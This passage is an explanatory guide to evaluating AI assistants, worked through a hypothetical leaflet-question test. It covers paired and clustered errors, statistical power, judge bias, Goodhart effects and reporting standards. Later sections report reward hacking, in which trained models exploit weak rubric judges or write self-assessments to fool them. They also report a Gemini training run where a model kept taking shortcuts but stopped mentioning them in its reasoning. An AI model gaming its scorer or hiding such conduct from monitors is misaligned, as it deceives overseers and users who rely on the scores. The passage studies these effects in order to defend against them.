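The standard error is √(0.188 / 400) = 2.2 points, and the interval narrows to between −0.3 and +8.3. Pairing helps because a hard question tends to lower both scores, and anything that affects both models equally cancels out in the difference. Miller describes this as a gain in precision that requires no extra answers. Pairing requires the result for every question, which many published evaluations leave out.

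The *sign test* uses the same 76 questions. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 46 to 30 would happen about one time in twelve. Another common method, the *bootstrap*, draws 400 questions at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the gap varies. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), a study of free-text question answering, drew 10,000 such samples and kept all the results for each question together. Wang shows that the sign test, the bootstrap and the variance formula give essentially the same answer when there are enough questions.

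Sampling several answers per question helps more in a paired comparison of two models than when measuring one model, because pairing removes much of the noise from question difficulty but none of the noise from sampling answers. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the sampling noise was usually larger than the question noise left after pairing. On the 164 questions of HumanEval, for example, two models that score about 50% typically have to differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and only 2 to 4 points with pairing and many answers per question.

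This is consistent with Messing's result, which concerned the precision of accuracy estimates, where differences between questions made up most of the variance. If half the paired variance in the leaflet test came from sampling answers, ten answers per question would lower the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.6, and no number of repeats could lower it below 1.5.

All of Wang's data came from tests with right and wrong answers, so the balance may differ for advice to patients. Having pharmacists score the 7,200 extra answers would also be expensive.

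### Questions about the same leaflet

The 400 questions come from 100 leaflets, four from each, but the calculations so far treat them as unrelated. If one leaflet has a confusing table that A reads better than B does, A may score higher on all four questions about that leaflet, and those four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

When each group has m questions and the correlation between results within a group is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

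1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Survey statisticians call this the *design effect*. In a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between the differences in the two models' results. A leaflet's difficulty doesn't matter if it is the same for both models, because subtracting one result from the other cancels it.

With a correlation of 0.1, the factor for the leaflet test is 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3, so the 400 questions are worth about 308 unrelated ones. These are the three versions of the comparison:

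| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 3.0 points | −1.9 to +9.9 |
| Paired by question | 2.2 points | −0.3 to +8.3 |
| Paired, allowing for shared leaflets | 2.5 points | −0.8 to +8.8 |

The last row is the one to report. It depends on the correlation, which the evaluators would have to estimate from their data. If the correlation were 0.3, the standard error would return to 3.0 points, eliminating the benefit of pairing. Miller gives a *clustered standard error* that avoids estimating the correlation separately by summing the products of every pair of results within each group.

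The correction can be much larger than in the leaflet test. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage of text, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. This threefold difference means that DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 unrelated ones would. The clustered standard error was 88% larger than the ordinary one on MGSM, which has each maths problem in several languages, and 10% larger on RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage.

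Ignoring the groups can make a confidence interval much too narrow. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which turns each school problem into many versions by changing details such as names and numbers. Across repeated samples of 100 questions, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each question came from a different original problem, and 9.2 points when the sample contained ten versions of each of ten problems. The ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so with ten original problems they contained the true score only about half the time.

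Clustered methods also fail when there are very few groups. Qiu tried a bootstrap that resampled whole patterns instead of single problems. With ten patterns, its 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, with tasks from only two software projects, the equivalent intervals contained it 53% of the time, because two projects give almost no information about how much projects differ.

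To fix this, Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier results and uses it to widen the ordinary interval. For average scores on tests with few sources, this raised the success rate to between 93% and 98%. The leaflet test has 100 leaflets, so its evaluators can rely on an ordinary clustered standard error.

### How many questions the comparison needs

The interval from −0.8 to +8.8 includes zero, so the test does not show that A is better. It doesn't show that the two are equally good either, since A could be almost nine points ahead. To conclude that the assistants are close enough to choose between them on tone, the health service would have to set a margin beforehand, such as three points either way, and find that the whole interval lies within it.

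*Power* is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size. Evaluators usually aim for 80%, and the number of questions they need is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gap².

The 1.96 sets the 5% rate of false alarms and the 0.84 sets the power. For a true gap of 4 points, with the variance of 0.188 increased by the design effect of 1.3,

n = 7.85 × 0.245 / 0.04² ≈ 1,200 questions.

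The health service used a third of that number. If A really is 4 points better, the service's test had only about a 37% chance of finding a significant difference. The smallest gap the test could detect with 80% power was 6.9 points.

A test with too few examples can also overestimate the difference between two models. With a standard error of 2.5 points, A's measured lead must exceed 4.8 points to be significant. If the true lead is 4 points, every test of this size that finds A significantly better will overestimate its lead.

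The 1,200 questions should come from 300 leaflets, still with four questions each. If the evaluators instead wrote more questions about the same 100 leaflets, they would need about 110 per leaflet, or 11,000 in total, to reach the same precision. If they could find enough leaflets to ask only one question about each, they would need about 920 questions.

In Miller's own example, detecting a 3-point gap similarly takes 969 independent questions, so Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. Collecting several answers to each question can partly make up for having too few questions. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

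### Small samples

The service might want a separate score for overdose questions, because a mistake there could kill someone. Suppose the test has 20 of them and model A passes all 20. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 20) = 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. But a model that fails one overdose question in ten would still pass all 20 about 12% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that evaluators shouldn't use the formula with fewer than a few hundred items. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. The bootstrap also gave intervals that were too narrow. It can't help with the overdose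 questions because the model passed all 20, so every resample also contains 20 passes and the interval has zero width.

They recommend two alternative intervals for a single score. The *Wilson interval* includes every true pass rate that could plausibly have produced the observed result, judging each rate by the standard error it implies. For 20 passes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. A *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior belief about the pass rate and updates it with the results. With a prior in which every pass rate is equally likely, the interval for the same 20 passes runs from 84% to 99.9%.

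Bowyer and colleagues gave the Bayesian method some advantage in their simulations by drawing the true scores from the same distribution that the method assumed. When they varied this, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual ones. With all 400 leaflet questions, the choice of interval hardly matters, since the Wilson interval for A's score differs from the usual one by about a quarter of a point at each end.

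A Bayesian analysis can also estimate how probable it is that A is better, which is what a buyer is most likely to ask. If the evaluators treat every gap as equally likely before the test, the leaflet results give a probability of about 95% that A has the higher pass rate. This sounds stronger than an interval that includes zero, but it comes from the same estimate and standard error. The probability also depends on the prior. If the evaluators expected the models to be similar, with a standard deviation of 3 points around no difference, it falls to 89%.

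For small groups of questions, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Bayesian version of the mixed models that Keller and colleagues use. The software, from the UK AI Security Institute, analyses all the groups together and partly pools their results. If A passed only 6 of 10 questions about children's doses but 78% of all questions, its estimated pass rate for children's doses would fall between 60% and 78%. The estimate would be closer to 60% if A's results varied a lot from topic to topic.

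Luettgau and colleagues say the method gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, though ten answers leave considerable uncertainty under any method. It is most useful when groups resemble each other. If children's doses are unusually hard, pooling would make A look safer than it is, so the service should publish the raw count beside the pooled estimate.

### Testing many qualities or models at once

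If A and B were equally good on five unrelated qualities, and the evaluators tested each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. The qualities of an answer are usually correlated, which lowers this chance, but evaluators who test enough of them will eventually find a difference.

*Holm's method* is a common correction for multiple tests. It sorts the results by *p-value*, which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models were equal. With five tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/5 = 0.01, the next below 0.05/4 = 0.0125, and so on until one fails. Suppose the p-values are 0.004 for correctness, 0.02 for tone, 0.03 for completeness, 0.2 for faithfulness and 0.6 for safety. Three are below 0.05, but only the difference in correctness remains significant after the correction, because the p-value for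 tone is above 0.0125.

Ranking models requires even more comparisons. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) demonstrated statistical software by reanalysing the published MMLU scores of nine older models, which form 36 pairs. After Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, even though the test had 14,042 questions. These three gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points, and each would have been significant as the only comparison. Some might also have been significant after correction if the results had been paired by question, but Chandrahas had only the overall scores.

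Luettgau and colleagues argue that no correction is needed if a single hierarchical model estimates all the differences together. The model's partial pooling pulls extreme results towards the average, so chance findings are less likely to stand out. The argument is reasonable for similar tests, but it depends on the model describing the data well, whereas Holm's method works however the tests are related.

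The health service can avoid most of the problem by naming its main comparison in advance. It would compare the models on the pass standard once, at the 5% level, and report differences on separate qualities as leads to follow up. It shouldn't apply a strict correction when it is looking for dangerous faults, such as B handling overdoses worse, because a missed fault could kill someone, while a false alarm would take a pharmacist an afternoon to check.

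### Errors that more questions cannot fix

The interval from −0.8 to +8.8 describes how much A's lead in the judge's verdicts might change with new questions and new answers. It assumes that everything else about the test is right. Suppose A and B are equally good, but the judge passes A's answers 4 percentage points more often because they are longer. If the evaluators asked 40,000 questions about 10,000 leaflets, the interval would be about +3.5 to +4.5, and they would be almost certain that A was better even though it wasn't.

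Messing showed this effect with simulations and Chatbot Arena data. As the number of items grew, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often, because the intervals shrank while the error from the choice of judge and prompt stayed the same. In Messing's studies of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for the choice of judge and prompt.

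*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows that asking more questions can't remove all the uncertainty in comparing two systems. One judge may like a particular system more than other judges do. Adding judges reduces the variance from such preferences, but adding questions does not. Anand collected 350,000 scores from nine judges on a scale from 0 to 5. With a single judge and unlimited questions, two systems would still have to differ by between 0.40 and 1.09 points, depending on the test, to stand out from the noise. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points.

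Those limits are somewhat high because Anand's panel included a deliberately weak judge and used a generic rubric. Current judges disagreed less. When Anand asked judges to choose the better of two answers instead of scoring them, the disagreement almost disappeared, but position bias gave the answer shown first an advantage of 8.6 percentage points.

Using several judges and templates, and including the variation between them in the standard error, produces a confidence interval that better reflects the uncertainty. The interval still doesn't account for errors that all the judges share. If every judge favours long answers, for example, averaging their scores doesn't remove that bias.

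The choice of questions can mislead in the same way. The leaflet interval applies only to the test's mix of questions, and a larger share of complex questions would favour B. An interval also cannot show that the pass standard is suitable. An answer that leaves out something the patient needs can pass every time, and a larger test would only measure more precisely how often that happens.

Messing treats the judge's correctness and the test's coverage as questions of validity, which need evidence from outside the evaluation. For the health service, that means pharmacists' verdicts on a random sample of answers, a record of what patients ask, and patients' reports of whether they knew what to do after reading the reply.

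## Keeping a score meaningful once developers optimise for it

The calculations so far apply to fixed versions of A and B. Suppose the health service announces that it will repeat the test next year and buy the assistant with the higher pass rate. Both developers will adjust their models to raise their pass rates, and some of the changes that work won't help patients. A *Goodhart effect* occurs when a measure stops tracking what it stood for because people, or a training process, optimise for it.

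### Four ways a target goes wrong

The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind it, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise. Each could affect the leaflet test:

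| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Leaflet example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A score is quality plus some error, so the top score is partly a lucky error | The service buys the variant with the highest pass rate, and it does worse on new questions |
| Extremal | Score and quality rise together in the usual range but not beyond it | Answers of 80 words beat answers of 20, so a developer trains for length until patients can't find the instruction |
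| Causal | A feature accompanies quality without producing it | Careful answers often quote the leaflet, so a developer adds a quotation to every answer, including the wrong ones |
| Adversarial | Someone manipulates the measure on purpose | A developer learns which judge the service uses and trains its model to exploit that judge's mistakes |

These mechanisms need different remedies. Testing on new questions would expose a variant that scored well by luck, but a pointless quotation could raise the pass rate on new questions too. *Embedded Agency* treats the regressional effect as the easiest to beat, because an evaluator can estimate how much of a high score is luck and subtract it. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate, because evaluators can't tell from ordinary answers where the score stops tracking quality.

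### Why free text is more exposed than labels

The developer of a spam filter can also optimise for a score, for instance by adjusting the filter until it does well on the same 1,000 test emails. But the filter can only answer "spam" or "not spam", and on new emails it can only score higher by matching the agreed labels more often. A model that writes free text can give far more answers, including bad ones that its scorer would mistakenly pass, and training can lead the model to produce them without anyone intending it.

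The leaflet judge, for example, passes 30% of unacceptable answers, but this is an average over the bad answers the assistants happened to write. If training taught A to write all its bad answers in a style the judge accepts, A's pass rate would rise from 78% to 92% with no increase in good answers.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

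score = true quality + bias + noise.

A score is biased if it gives credit for length, flattery, or a model's assurance that its own answer is correct. This bias is systematic, so a model can learn to exploit it, whereas noise varies from one answer to the next and mostly averages out over a long training run. Exploiting the bias is a form of *reward hacking*, which means raising a training score in ways that don't serve its purpose.

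### Picking the luckiest variant

A developer can get an inflated score without training against the judge. Suppose it makes ten equally good variants of A, tests each on 400 questions and submits the one with the highest score. Each score has a standard error of 2.1 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest of ten is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero. The winner's score should therefore be 1.54 × 2.1 = 3.2 points too high, which is most of A's original lead over B.

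The gain is smaller if all ten variants answer the same questions. An easy set of questions raises every score, so it can't help one variant beat another. If the correlation between the errors in the variants' scores is ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The correlation between A's and B's results on the leaflet questions is 0.48, which would cut the gain to 2.3 points. Variants of a single model would probably be more alike than A and B, so the gain would be smaller still.

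| Equally good variants tested | 2 | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain with independent errors (points) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Expected gain with a correlation of 0.5 (points) | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Real variants usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's advantage is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give a formula for that part in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If true quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, the real share of an apparent advantage is

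variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of error).

Suppose the variants' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the same as the standard error of each measured score. The highest-scoring of ten variants will look about 4.6 points better than the average variant, but only half of that lead will be real. The developer is right to pick that variant, but the health service should use new questions to measure its pass rate.

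### When more optimisation makes answers worse

Luck of this kind only exaggerates an improvement, and the variant with the higher score is still better on average. But Gao and colleagues showed that stronger optimisation can make answers worse while their score keeps rising.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because buying enough human ratings would have cost too much, and treated that model's scores as the true reward. It trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the larger one would score higher. It then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller reward models and measured how the true reward changed.

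One method was *best-of-n selection*, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The true reward followed the curve

R = d(a − bd).

R is the gain in true reward over the original model, so it starts at zero. The constant a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how fast the gains shrink and then reverse. Both depend on the small reward model. The distance d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the original model would write. The KL divergence is the average, over selected answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under selection divided by its probability under the original model. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

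With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the true reward peaks at d = 2.5, where R is 1.25, and returns to zero at d = 5. These are the values along the way:

| Answers to choose from (n) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d | 0 | 1.18 | 1.90 | 2.43 | 3.16 |
| True reward R | 0 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers, and it peaks at about 1,400. With these values, losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers, so someone who only selects among answers is unlikely to do that much damage. Training is riskier because each step starts from the model the last step produced, so the changes build up. Gao and colleagues found a similar curve, R = d(a − b log d), with its own constants, for *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts the model itself to earn higher scores.

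The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, a common safeguard, worked no better than stopping the training early.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal effects, which arise as the language model starts to write answers unlike any that the reward model was trained on. Regressional effects with bell-curve errors can't explain it, because the true reward would then keep rising with the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that the distribution of the errors can also matter. If huge errors are common enough compared with huge differences in quality, a higher score goes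 with lower quality among the highest-scoring cases. A judge that occasionally gives full marks to a dangerous answer because of its odd layout makes this kind of error.

The experiment is now old, and its "true" reward came from another model, so it could not measure any gap between that model's scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warned that their language models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of adding more ratings, which a developer with a limited budget would most want to know.

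### Training against rubrics and judges

Many developers now train models on a language-model judge's verdicts, with a separate rubric for each question. A rubric specifies exactly what an answer needs, which might make it harder to exploit than one overall score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies then scored the same answers with the same rubrics, but their scores played no part in the training.

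Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria the training judge had just begun to credit that all three outside judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

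Before training, GPT-4o mini had agreed with the majority of the outside judges on 83% of the medical criteria. Even if a developer considers that rate good enough, it is weak evidence of how reliably GPT-4o mini will grade the answers a model writes after thousands of attempts to raise its score.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size. If the text were a patient leaflet, an error in the first group might be accepting "skip the missed tablet" when the criterion also requires a warning against doubling up. In the second, the judge might credit a warning that the answer only hints at. In the third, it might accept a general remark about side effects in place of the specific one the patient needs. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A stronger judge therefore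 makes fewer of these errors but still makes all three types.

A better judge also can't make up for an incomplete rubric. When the strong judge was used for medical training, the three outside judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions if they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% if they compared the answers without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

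The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to avoiding faults. Listing what an answer about a missed tablet should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The evidence is a correlation, though, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each training set-up only once, and all the graders were language models. A bias towards long answers is unlikely to explain the result, since the judges preferred the shorter answers when they didn't have the rubric.

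Some models learn to fool the judge more directly. In an earlier study that Mahmoud and colleagues cite, models trained on rubrics did this by writing long assessments of their own work. *RubricArmor* (2026) reviews several such findings and proposes fixing faults in a rubric before training begins.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the same rubric but removes a random selection of its criteria at every training step, so the model never trains against a fixed list. The method raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on the hardest HealthBench questions and 7% on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions. It worked best when it removed 30% to 50% of the criteria. The method is useful and adds little computation, but gains of this size suggest that it only partly solves the problem.

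### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Developers can also optimise for votes from real people. Chatbot Arena ranks models by applying the Bradley–Terry method to visitors' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies had tested many private versions of a model on the site and published only one result. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

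To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The advantage was larger in simulations. The paper gives it as about 100 points from ten variants and also as about 50 points from twenty, figures that can't describe the same simulation.

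LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimated the advantage from luck at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and said this advantage would fade as new visitors voted. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped. An accompanying note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argued that the simulation did not separate picking a lucky variant from picking a better one, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

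LMArena is right about how much luck raises the top score. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 equally good variants should then score about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure and far below 100. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning only 51.6% of votes. The identical copies had wider intervals, of about 20 points either way, and two such scores would differ by 17 points or more by chance about a quarter of the time.

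Luck is only part of the problem. A company that tests 27 versions will find the one that Arena's visitors like best, and fresh votes won't remove that advantage because the visitors do prefer that version. Whether other users would also prefer it depends on how closely their questions and tastes match the visitors'. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, objected that letting companies hide their weaker results encourages them to game the ranking and deprives everyone else of useful information.

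Singh and colleagues also found that increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language-model judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would gain as much in human votes. That objection is fair, but such a narrow gain is still a reason to be careful with a ranking that developers train for.

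Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private tests, perhaps at three variants at a time. LMArena kept private testing open to all developers, but promised to mark a released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The new votes help correct for a lucky score, but they don't remove the incentive that worried Willison.

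### Adjusting a ranking for length and style

If voters favour long answers, a leaderboard can estimate the effect of length and subtract it. One way is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[(r_A − r_B) + g(L_A − L_B)]).

L is the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and g is the advantage each extra hundred words brings, estimated from all the votes. Suppose raters prefer A's answers 60% of the time, A's answers are always 100 words longer, and g is 0.3. As before, a 60% win rate means a total advantage of 0.405, of which length accounts for 0.3. The remaining 0.105 corresponds to a win rate of about 53% against answers of the same length. The same method works for headings, lists or any other feature a program can count.

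The adjustment can take credit away from an answer that is longer because it includes a warning the patient needs. Developers can also get around it by switching to a feature that the formula leaves out, such as a flattering tone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Correcting a finished ranking is a different task, but the result is a reason not to assume that length is the only feature a model can exploit. The health service should publish adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side and read some of the answers when the gap between them is large.

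### Penalising what a model admits

A penalty can make a measure less reliable, just as a reward can. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Afterwards, fewer shortcuts were visible in the reasoning, but the model was still taking them.

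According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

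This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google gives the result as an example of why it avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

The health service could make the same mistake if its judge failed any answer whose reasoning admits to guessing a dose. A developer who trained on those verdicts might get a model that guesses just as often but no longer says so, and the service would lose its easiest way of spotting the guesses. The service should score whether the dose is correct and use the reasoning only for monitoring.

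### Why benchmarks drove progress anyway

The history of machine learning suggests that benchmarks can stay useful even when developers compete on them. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2025) sets out the usual objections, including Goodhart's law, and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In theory they shouldn't have worked, but ImageNet guided real improvements in image recognition for years while researchers competed hard for better scores on it.

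Benchmarks can also expose methods that don't work. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt, describes a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark on which the most advanced AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods. Without a shared test, the developers of those systems could have kept claiming that their systems were better.

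A ranking can stay accurate even when the scores behind it are too high. If a year of tuning adds five points to both A's and B's pass rates without improving either, A's 83% and B's 79% are both inflated, but A still leads by four points. Hardt's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, treats the reliability of rankings under such heavy test reuse as something that still needs explaining.

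However, ImageNet is a classification test, and its labels stayed the same no matter how hard researchers competed. A judge of free text accepts some kinds of bad answer more often than others, so a developer that learns to exploit this can overtake a rival with better answers. Hardt's argument is a good reason to keep using benchmarks and to trust their rankings more than their scores, but it applies less strongly to free text than to labels. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) writes that developers now know much more about raising scores than anyone knows about building meaningful benchmarks for the most advanced models.

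### Protecting the leaflet test

The health service has four main defences, and each one stops something different.

*Held-out judges* are judges that developers never train against. They are cheap, and a growing gap between their verdicts and the usual judge's is an early sign that the score is becoming less meaningful. But they may share the usual judge's weaknesses, as Mahmoud and colleagues' weak and strong judges did. At least one of them should compare answers without the rubric, since even a judge that follows the rubric perfectly will miss whatever it leaves out.

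*Rotating the questions* prevents memorisation and removes the luck from a score, because a variant that scored well by chance on the old questions has no advantage on the new ones. It does not correct a judge's bias towards long answers, which will affect scores on the new questions too. Rotating the judge or retraining it on new human ratings helps more with that. From their curves for reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues estimated, but did not test, that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, adds b × d × log k to the final true reward. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four.

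*Limiting submissions* only modestly reduces the gain from luck. If errors are independent, cutting the number of variants from ten to three lowers the expected gain from 3.2 points to 1.8. Retesting on new questions removes it entirely. A limit is more useful against a developer that submits one version after another to work out what the judge rewards, but it doesn't stop a developer from building a copy of the test and practising in private.

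*Audits by raters* are expensive, but they can catch failures that all the judges share. Suppose A's developer has spent a year tuning it for the leaflet test. The judge's pass rate rises from 78% to 88%, while the share of A's answers that pharmacists would accept falls from 80% to 76%. This could happen if the judge now passes 95% of A's good answers and, because A has learned what it likes, 66% of the bad ones. The health service might try to correct the new pass rate with last year's error rates, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. It would get

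(0.88 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 97%.

The correction that worked last year now overstates A's quality by 21 points, more than the raw score does. Evaluators therefore need a new calibration set whenever a model could have adapted to the judge. If pharmacists labelled a random sample of 200 answers, they should find that the judge's scores are about 12 points too high, with a standard error of about 3 points, so the error would be easy to detect.

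Optimisation can eventually mislead raters as well. Gao and colleagues note that people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they wanted. A pharmacist with 200 answers to read may likewise pass one that sounds careful but isn't. The service should have pharmacists check doses and warnings against the leaflet, and should not show either developer the audited questions or the pharmacists' verdicts.

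## What a trustworthy evaluation report states

A hospital manager who reads only that A scored 78% and B scored 74% will probably buy A, without knowing that its lead almost disappears with other prompt templates or that B is ahead on harder questions. The health service's evaluators know both facts, and their report should include enough detail for readers to find such problems without repeating the test.

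### Twelve entries and the errors they reveal

The claim comes first because it determines what the rest of the report has to support.

| Entry | What to include | Error a reader could find |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and intended use | The decision, the users and the setting | A hospital chooses a general medical chatbot from a test on leaflets |
| Qualities and hard failures | Definitions, any weights, and what fails an answer outright | A pleasant tone makes up for wrong doses |
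| Source and mix of items | Who wrote the questions, when, and the share of each type | Easy questions decide the result |
| Contamination checks | Searches for leaks, who has seen the questions, and any web access | One model had already seen the questions |
| Model, prompts and settings | Exact versions, test dates, full prompts and all settings | A length limit cut off one model's answers |
| Scoring method | The rubric, any reference answers, and who or what gave the marks | Stock phrases earn marks |
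| Rater agreement | The raters' expertise, how often they agreed, and how they settled disputes | The "correct" verdicts depend on who gave them |
| Judge | Version, prompt, error rates on each model's answers, and any correction | The judge favours one model's style |
| Items and groups | The number of leaflets as well as questions | The interval is too narrow |
| Intervals | An interval for the lead, and the sources of chance it covers | Luck could explain the lead |
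| Variants | Every template and setting tried, including discarded ones | The score is the best of ten |
| Released answers | The verdict on each question and a sample of full answers | Mistakes that the evaluators never looked for |

A report should claim no more than its test can support, such as "The judge passed more of A's answers with this template and this mix of questions." No set of 400 questions could establish that "A is the better assistant," because that claim covers every patient and every question.

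A report should also state exactly which test each score comes from. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH. Artificial Analysis published that figure as the model's accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, one version of the benchmark. Another score labelled "MATH" could cover different questions.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival's 87% may not be a real improvement. When both models answered the same questions, readers also need an interval for the difference between their scores, because checking whether the separate intervals overlap is a poor test of a lead. If A had passed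 all 296 questions that B passed and 16 more, their separate intervals would overlap as much as they do now, but A would have won all 16 questions on which they differed, which would almost never happen by chance.

ISED also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. If A's developer paid for the test, a buyer may want a second test run by someone else.

### What the existing guidance covers

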